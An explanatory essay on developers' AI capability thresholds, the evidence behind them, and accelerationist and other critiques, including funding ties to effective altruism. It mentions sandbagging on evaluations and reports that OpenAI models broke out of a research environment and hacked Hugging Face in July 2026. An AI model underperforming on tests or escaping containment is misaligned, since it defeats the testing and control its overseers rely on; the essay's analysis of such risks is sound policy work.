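# Do AI capability thresholds rest on evidence? The accelerationist objection examined

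## What are capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The dangerous abilities are mainly helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research with little human involvement. The safeguards include deployment measures that limit misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and security measures that protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.

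The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers have since built on them, so the dispute over whether the thresholds rest on evidence is partly about law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as regulation that used the frameworks as a foundation. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

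Accelerationists are prominent among the critics. In the AI debate, the term means people who think companies should develop AI faster and with fewer safety restrictions, usually because they expect large benefits and consider delay harmful. The term spread through effective accelerationism, an online movement that appeared in 2022, and commentators now also apply it to investors and officials with similar aims.

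The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with given resources. Many effective altruists give to global health or animal welfare, and part of the movement funds work on catastrophic risks, including AI and pandemics. Accelerationists object that capability thresholds turn those funders' fears into policy without observed harm to justify them. Observed harm here means damage that has already happened and can be traced to the use of an AI model.

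### From threat model to safeguard

OpenAI's handling of biological weapons shows how a framework works. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is still in force, starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which of those steps AI would make easier. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). At the first threshold, it is concerned with a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

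OpenAI tracks a danger and sets a threshold for it only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths, evaluators can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the tools available around 2021 would not have let the same kind of actor cause it at the same scale and cost.

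This last condition matters for the accelerationist objection because a developer that looks for harms nobody could cause without frontier AI will, at least for a while, have no record of them. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that significant safeguards may be necessary against "harms that have never been realized". The absence of past incidents is therefore expected, but it means the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

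Developers often express a threshold as uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Testers then estimate whether a model gives that much help. OpenAI first runs automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would signal a possible crossing. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, can then order slower work such as expert probing or a study in a wet lab, where researchers handle biological materials. The panel reviews all the results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Both companies therefore judge for themselves whether a model they want to sell has crossed a threshold.

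The last part of a framework is its safeguards. At its first biological threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain filters for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around a model's restrictions), and security controls.

The inference from test results to real-world danger can fail at any step. A model may do very well on every written test and still not help anyone build a weapon, if the tests leave out the hard part of the job. It may also do badly because the testers did not know how to bring out its full abilities. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

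### The thresholds compared

OpenAI has two levels in each area. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The ones below come from the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025.

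| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. Novel weapons: it can stand in for scarce world-class specialists. | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without people. | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. |
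| Cyberattack | No threshold. | High: it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: it develops "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal. | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale. |
| AI research and autonomy | It can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation. A separate threshold covers AI systems placed where they could commit grave sabotage. | High: it is worth a capable mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | AI progress speeds up substantially over historical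 rates, or the model can do the work of any AI research team at comparable cost. Separate levels cover reasoning that could help a model undermine human control. |

(A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

Several of these differences affect what would count as evidence. Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber levels refer to expected harm, so applying them requires some estimate of how many people would try to cause such harm and how often they would succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe an ability, which testers can probe more directly, and leave that estimate in the threat model.

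Another difference is the baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is set relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A threshold with a frozen baseline measures what AI as a whole has added since that year, rather than what one more model adds to a world that already has many. If an accelerationist asks what difference the newest release makes, the answer could therefore be "very little" even when the model is well past the threshold.

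Anthropic's threshold for AI research refers to a doubled pace of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times more computing power and make their algorithms three times more efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares this pace with both the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026 and admits that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize".

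### How firmly the thresholds bind

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The October 2024 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept that commitment. The May 2025 version still allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the thresholds or already had the required safeguards, though the company could use interim measures if it could not implement those safeguards immediately.

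Version 3.0, released in February 2026, ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic must still delay only for models past the AI research threshold, and only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk and it has yet to match them. Its firmest remaining duties are procedural, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months.

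Anthropic has acted despite the looser wording of its policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company amended its share prospectus to state that it had met the AI research threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy leaves the company free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it no longer gives outsiders a text they could hold the company to.

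OpenAI's wording is stricter. The company will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and at the Critical level it must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate protections. However, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

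The halt clause was nearly tested in August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and an indefinite hold on its largest planned training run. Both were partly a response to a separate security incident. Some Astra training continued under tighter controls. OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the framework. Since early 2025, Google DeepMind has presented its protective measures as recommendations for the industry and made its own adoption of them depend partly on what others do.

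Developers have also dropped or demoted thresholds. Anthropic's first policy included one for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without help. In October 2024 the company decided that the level of this ability it had first chosen did not call for the stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI moved the same ability to a list of research topics because the threat model for it was not mature enough, and it removed political persuasion from its framework. Some early thresholds were guesses, as the accelerationists suspect, but developers withdrew them when the reasoning did not hold up.

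### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to collect and the most plentiful. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, for instance questions on how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Testers can run it on every new model and compare the results with those of human experts. A high score shows that the model can give the right answers in that format, but not that those answers would help a person make progress in the laboratory. A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability and the model did not underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

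In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model. The group without it, called the control group, shows how well people would do anyway, and the difference between the groups is the uplift. This is the only one of the four methods that directly measures whether AI causes people to do better, but such studies are slow, expensive and usually small. If four of 40 people succeed without AI and six of 40 succeed with it, the success rate is 50% higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also work on harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, for a limited time, and often with a model that newer ones have surpassed by the time the study is published.

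Incident reports record what people have done with AI. Examples include developers' accounts of banned users, police cases, and security firms' studies of attacks. Only these reports can show that harm has occurred. Even a well-documented case may not show whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model, and case counts omit incidents that nobody detected or disclosed. If a type of event would be very rare anyway, a few years without one provide little information about the risk.

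Expert forecasts fill this gap. Researchers ask specialists, or people with a good record of prediction, how likely a harm is and how much a given AI ability would change the odds. Only this method directly addresses unprecedented catastrophes. The answers depend on who takes part and how the question is worded, and nobody can check a forecast of a one-in-a-thousand event against a single outcome. Developers also make their own forecasts. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met the AI research threshold. It based that decision on "what we expect from future models", as Zinner quotes from the filing, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

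### Showing danger and failing to show safety

A model can fall under a threshold's safeguards either because testers find that it has the dangerous ability or because they cannot rule it out. The second finding is much weaker, since it can mean that the model is close to the threshold or only that the tests are too crude to tell. Applying the safeguards when testers cannot rule the ability out is called precautionary activation.

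Anthropic wrote this burden of proof into its policy in October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. If staff could not make that case, the stronger safeguards applied, which first happened in May 2025. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on the policy's update page that confidently ruling out the AI research threshold then in force was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

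With Astra, OpenAI went from the weaker finding to the stronger one in under a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability. OpenAI began to monitor every use of the model with tools before it had confirmed that the model met the threshold. By 1 September, after further evaluations, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did.

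Doubt does not always lead to more safeguards. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic held this judgment "with some uncertainty" and released the companion model Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as before. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's gives a figure for how much doubt is too much.

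## What do accelerationists say is wrong with the thresholds?

The accelerationist objection is slightly older than the thresholds. In June 2023, three months before Anthropic published the first framework, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the debate about AI had become a moral panic. He sorted the people who wanted restrictions into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms economists borrow from Prohibition. Baptists sincerely believe that society needs protection, while bootleggers expect to profit from the new rules. By bootleggers he meant the heads of AI companies, who he believes want the government to shield them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

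Andreessen counted some safety researchers as bootleggers too, because they are "paid to be doomers". "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. He made a better argument about method, asking those who fear that AI will kill everyone "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know "when we are getting into a danger zone". He complained that they mostly reply that nobody can prove it won't happen.

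Capability thresholds partly address that complaint, since each one specifies an ability that testers can look for. Andreessen's question still applies in a narrower form, which is whether the developers had good reasons for setting the thresholds where they did.

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) came out in October, about a month after Anthropic's first policy, but it does not discuss capability thresholds. It attacks caution about technology in general. Andreessen declared "We believe in accelerationism" and argued that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, since AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that his list of enemy ideas included "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle".

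### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up the argument. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 14 October 2025). Regulatory capture means that companies bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Sacks was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about building powerful systems that their makers do not fully understand. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

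Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, joined in the same week. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that he attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make AI law for the whole country. Roytburg (2025) reported that by November Sacks was speaking of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

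Neither man mentioned capability thresholds in these remarks. They were criticizing state law, and Anthropic was the only major developer to have backed California's SB-53. Their criticism bears indirectly on thresholds because SB-53 builds on the companies' frameworks. Someone who thinks Anthropic obtained the law by spreading fear has reason to distrust those frameworks too.

Sacks came a little closer to discussing thresholds in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a public argument between Sacks, the investor Gavin Baker and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. (The DMV is the state office where Americans queue for driving licences.) Sacks predicted that an AI regulator would make new models wait for tests and approval while Chinese developers faced no such constraints. He was objecting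 to a government agency with the power to approve every developer's models. Thresholds can also delay a release, but developers apply them to their own models.

### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. The reaction was quick. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Parker Thayer, who researches the funding of political groups, saw the start of a well-funded publicity operation for restrictive laws, and that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called it a "psy op". The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, calling the movement's ideology "dangerous". President Trump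 wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax.

Trump's allies then singled out Amodei. In *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe a memo they obtained that was circulating in the White House, written by an outside political adviser to Trump. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement. Much of the memo, as Curi and Caputo describe it, concerns shrimp welfare, veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds. They mention no argument in it about thresholds or about what any model can do.

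Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 social media posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One targeted METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete without help. This was about as close as the campaign came to the evidence behind thresholds, since these measurements bear directly on whether a model can do research or act on its own. The other lines included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and tying AI safety to the "woke left".

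Johnston traces much of the campaign to accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry (including Andreessen's own firm) and political groups the industry funds. He sympathises with the safety advocates, and he searched for accounts that were already promoting the backlash, so his sample cannot show how common their opinions were. He also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily. At most, he shows that some of the accusers have financial interests of their own, not whether their criticism of the evidence is right.

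### Four claims in one objection

None of these speakers has made a case against capability thresholds specifically, so anyone testing the objection has to build it from their more general attacks. The result contains four separate claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. Andreessen himself wrote that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives".

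One claim is that the thresholds come from a movement with a stake in them. The crude version is that effective altruists invent dangers to keep their grants coming. A stronger version, which doesn't assume that anyone is lying, is that people who already expected AI to be catastrophic went to work at the leading developers, helped to choose which dangers to track and where to set the levels, and now help to judge the results. If they share a mistake, few people inside the process are likely to catch it. This origin would not make a threshold wrong, but it would be a reason to give less weight to the developers' judgement, and the frameworks rely on that judgement a good deal. However, these companies earn their money by releasing models, so a developer that finds one of its models too dangerous to sell is acting against a much more obvious interest.

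Accelerationists also claim that no observed harm supports the thresholds. The best version of this argument starts from the very large number of people who have used capable chatbots since late 2022. If those chatbots had put weapons of mass murder within reach of novices, police should have found failed plots and botched attempts well before the first success. The fewer they find, the less believable the threat model becomes. This is a fair argument, but it now has to be made separately for each kind of threshold, because AI models have caused some harm. Kahn recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, though the harm was nowhere near a catastrophe.

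Accelerationists also argue that if no harm occurs, each early safeguard was a false alarm. In 2023, Andreessen objected to opponents who demanded precaution on the grounds that people like him could not rule out a future catastrophe. Sixteen months later, Anthropic wrote a similar burden of proof into its policy. Activating safeguards as a precaution blocks questions and delays releases, whether or not the danger is real. But "false alarm" implies that the model lacked the dangerous ability, and a year without harm cannot establish that, since working safeguards would also prevent harm. The deaths that Andreessen attributes to slower AI are also a forecast, so if thresholds must be based on observed harm, his case against delay must be too.

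Accelerationists' boldest claim is that thresholds for autonomy and AI research have no empirical basis. People have made biological weapons and carried out cyberattacks without AI, so researchers can study which steps were difficult, but nobody has yet seen AI research escape human control. The people who design these thresholds admit to some guesswork. Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) derives a threshold, a set of warning signs and matching protective measures from a threat model. It recommends that developers pause if they see the signs without having the protections. Its author called it rough and expressed limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its AI research threshold, which also suggests guesswork.

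Testers can measure how long a model works unaided, and companies can measure how much of their research it does, which refutes the claim that the thresholds have "no basis at all." The defensible claim is that nobody can tell from these measurements at what point the ability becomes dangerous. Sacks would probably go further. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes his outlook as a "goldilocks" one, in which AI improves gradually in a competitive market and the predictions of doom have already failed.

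Andreessen lists five common fears about AI and rejects four of them, but he agrees that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things". Every biological and cyber threshold starts from that premise. He can therefore only disagree with the developers about how much easier AI makes misuse and what to do about it. Uplift studies and incident records can help answer both questions.

### Sceptics who do not want to accelerate

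Many people who doubt the warnings don't want to speed AI up. Richard Seymour, writing from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls the talk of extinction "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that spreads the hype it claims to oppose. Seymour argues that an AI company that warns its product could end the world is also advertising the product's power. Serazio (2026) makes the same point in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, sees the extinction story as one the industry has imposed on everyone else.

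Seymour also argues that when researchers say a language model has a goal, they are describing a regularity in its output, much as someone might say that a thermostat wants the room warm. In his view, those who predict an AI takeover then treat this "goal" as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. If he is right, the case for thresholds that concern models undermining human control is weaker. His argument doesn't affect the biological and cyber thresholds for misuse, because a human attacker supplies the goal in those cases.

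Other critics on the left think AI is already doing plenty of observable harm and that the companies are warning about the wrong kind. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, names data centres and military AI. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. An accelerationist could use these critics' complaint that catastrophic risk is speculative, but would hardly welcome the restrictions that the rest of their argument implies. The left is also divided. The day after Jacobin published Seymour's essay, it published Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which criticised the habit of dismissing every warning as hype.

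In 2023, the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a version of the "interested movement" charge. They coined the label TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, as Mathur explains in *P(doom)* (2026). These include effective altruism, transhumanism and singularitarianism. Many accelerationists share the last two ideologies' hopes for technology, so the criticism applies to both camps.

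Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, objects mainly to who does the work. American regulators had aviation experts spend years on dull, realistic dangers, such as collisions with passenger jets, before writing rules for drones. Greenwood compares AI safety researchers to people paid to worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones. The comparison is unfair to anyone running a laboratory trial, but Greenwood reaches the opposite conclusion from Sacks, wanting ordinary expert regulation and objecting that speculation has replaced it. Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the doomers are mistaken, but he too sees real risks elsewhere. Some security specialists have had narrower doubts, including about what Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model showed about real attacks.

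People on both sides of the debate criticize effective altruists. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, attacks the movement for being too friendly to AI companies. Barnett considers himself an effective altruist but disagrees with most of the movement about slowing AI down, so knowing that someone belongs to it is a poor guide to what they want done.

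### How far does the reply to the motive charge reach?

The fullest reply comes from Scott Alexander, a blogger with long-standing ties to effective altruism. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) addresses three explanations for why AI companies warn of disaster, all of which he thinks are clearly false: that they want to make their product look powerful, to draw attention away from present harms, or to bring in rules that only large companies can meet.

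His first argument is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three founders of modern deep learning. Hinton is an imperfect example of an outsider because he worked at Google until 2023, but he left to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company in 2024.

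Alexander also shows that Amodei's worry predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. It is hard to see how either conversation could have been marketing for a company he founded years later.

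This is strong evidence against bad faith, and less partisan observers agree. Albergotti, a technology journalist with no obvious stake in the quarrel, concluded in 2025 that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But sincerity only partly answers Andreessen, who described his Baptists as sincere and claimed that other people would use their sincerity as cover.

Whether the charge of regulatory capture holds depends on whom the rules burden. Amodei told his critics in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to support proposals that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models. Those exemptions make the charge implausible for ordinary start-ups. They are a weaker defence when a new company wants to compete at the frontier, and Kahn, who sides with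 Amodei, admits that large firms generally find it easier to comply with regulation. A voluntary threshold is poorly suited to capture because it restricts only the company that adopts it. When Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models in November 2026, its rivals could still sell theirs. Capture becomes a risk when lawmakers require all companies to follow one company's framework.

Alexander's reply does not address the charge that the evidence is weak, and he does not offer it as a defence of thresholds. One of his best facts could even support the accelerationists' case. If Amodei was worried in 2013, his worry began as a theoretical argument, years before anyone could test a large language model for dangerous abilities. The worry may still be right, since people often suspect a danger before they can measure it, but how long someone has held a belief is no substitute for measurements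 made since.

The survey is similarly limited because it covers what researchers expect from AI over the long run, not whether they think a particular model helps a novice grow a pathogen or a developer has set a threshold at the right level. A researcher could put the chance of human extinction at 10% and still think OpenAI's biological threshold rests on the wrong tests.

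## Did effective-altruist funding shape the thresholds?

The charge that an interested movement produced the thresholds is partly about money, and much of that money is on public record. Most of it traces back to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the largest effective-altruism-linked funder of AI safety and biosecurity work. Its main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through the foundation Good Ventures.

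Politico made the charge in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first framework. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. The Senate majority leader's three chief allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's own records, which broadly support this account, list $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows and name their hosts, including Senator Martin Heinrich and the Pentagon's policy office.

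An Open Philanthropy spokesman told Politico that the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director said the programme did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico then found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the funder valued ideological diversity.

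Politico described a fight over licensing, a proposal to make companies get the government's permission before working on advanced AI. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received Open Philanthropy money that month, emailed a licensing plan to several people. He asked them to keep it off the public internet and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND replied that the plan was unfinished and that its rules stop any funder from influencing its conclusions. This is good evidence that the network had access to lawmakers, but it has little bearing on thresholds, which the companies wrote for themselves.

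### The billion-dollar count

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, tried to add up the network's funding in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. She counted half a billion dollars of effective-altruist money for work on existential risk from AI since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. She used the funders' websites and public donation databases, and left out spending on more immediate problems such as jobs, privacy and disinformation.

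Her total later passed $1 billion. In a post on X, preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it brought them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute, best known for an open letter asking developers to pause training for six months, therefore accounts for over 40% of even the larger figure. The rest is spread over hundreds of university labs, non-profits and blogs. The total shows how much these donors care about AI risk, but it doesn't separate out spending on thresholds.

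*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited the billion in November 2025 and claimed that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. His evidence was polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's funding that could explain this gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and "also poses some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agree.

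Pirate Wires, an online publication hostile to effective altruism, has since reported that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. That total includes their giving to causes other than AI safety. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, notes that philanthropists spent roughly $9 billion to $15 billion on climate in 2023, far more than they spend on AI safety. Neither figure helps much in judging whether the funding shaped the thresholds, because where the money went matters more than the total, and a few million dollars could be enough to shape one if well placed.

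### Following the grants

For the biological thresholds, the first grants to examine are those to SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Its researchers wrote two of the early studies of chatbots and biological weapons, and it later built a test of AI models' virology knowledge. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $1,420,937 over three years for research on risks from advanced biotechnology. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records another $4 million in November 2024 and lists grants of $3.43 million and $570,000 for detecting new pathogens early.

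Only one grant to SecureBio on record is specifically for AI, and it is small. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* lists $37,000 in March 2025 to measure how a group of human experts would do on the virology test, a human baseline of the sort critics had complained was missing. SecureBio could also spend its general support on AI work, so $37,000 is a minimum for its AI funding.

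RAND received far more, including $32 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy gave the first $5.5 million in April 2023. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million that October and three later gifts totalling $13.5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025. Politico reported a separate $10 million for biosecurity. Matheny put the discretionary money into technology policy training, a graduate school, a centre for research on China, and research for policymakers. The grant descriptions do not mention thresholds. RAND also does not depend on this one donor. More than half of its funding comes from the US government, according to Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a hostile report by a group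 that campaigns against censorship.

METR has a more direct connection to thresholds and a weaker one to Open Philanthropy. According to Giving What We Can, it helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023, when it was still the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center. Longterm Wiki records that Open Philanthropy gave the centre $265,000 in March 2022 (*Alignment Research Center — General Support*) and $1.25 million more that autumn (*Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*). Both grants were for the centre as a whole.

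Since becoming independent, METR has relied on other donors. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) lists the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott among the project's backers. METR's current list of funders does not name Open Philanthropy, though it ends with "many others". It does name Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Weiss-Blatt counts the Survival and Flourishing Fund as effective-altruist money. METR is therefore fairly independent of Open Philanthropy but much less independent of the wider movement.

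Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 to a group called Straumli for a benchmark of how well AI agents can attack computer systems. This is the clearest case of the funder paying for a measurement that a threshold needs. But a benchmark only measures that ability, and agents can score low on it.

### The people who moved between them

The personal connections are closer than the grants, and nearly all of them are with Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, among Anthropic's early investors. Moskovitz invested in a $124 million round in 2021 and told Politico that any returns would go back into philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants and recommended some of the RAND gifts, was one of Anthropic's four board members in 2023. He held no financial interest in the company. Matheny joined the trust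 that helps choose Anthropic's board.

Holden Karnofsky is the clearest example of someone who moved from effective-altruist funding to work on the frameworks. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, once shared a home with Dario Amodei, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* disclosed the marriage while he was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy and an unpaid adviser to METR. In early 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he has worked on the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. His career supports the claim that the same small circle funds the field, advises the evaluators and drafts the rules.

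But the version of the policy that Anthropic released a year after he arrived ended the company's unconditional promise to pause. That seems to count against the idea that effective altruists were using the policy to impose their fears on the industry.

Muehlhauser has come closest to claiming credit. Posting as lukeprog on a forum for effective altruists, he listed company scaling policies, the draft EU code of practice and the network of government AI safety institutes among the "concrete progress on worst-case AI risks". He attributed that progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view, and said many of them had read warnings about AI years earlier. He did not say that his grants had paid for the policies.

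It is documented that effective altruists invested in Anthropic, sat on its board, helped to invent the type of policy it uses and now help to revise it. No grant record or memo shows a funder choosing a threshold or setting its level, so the claim that funders did this is an inference. The inference is stronger for Anthropic than for its rivals. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, six years before OpenAI had a framework, and the movement's known ties to Google DeepMind are little more than some sympathetic staff. Yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose to track much the same dangers as Anthropic. They may have copied Anthropic, shared its beliefs, or reached the same answer independently.

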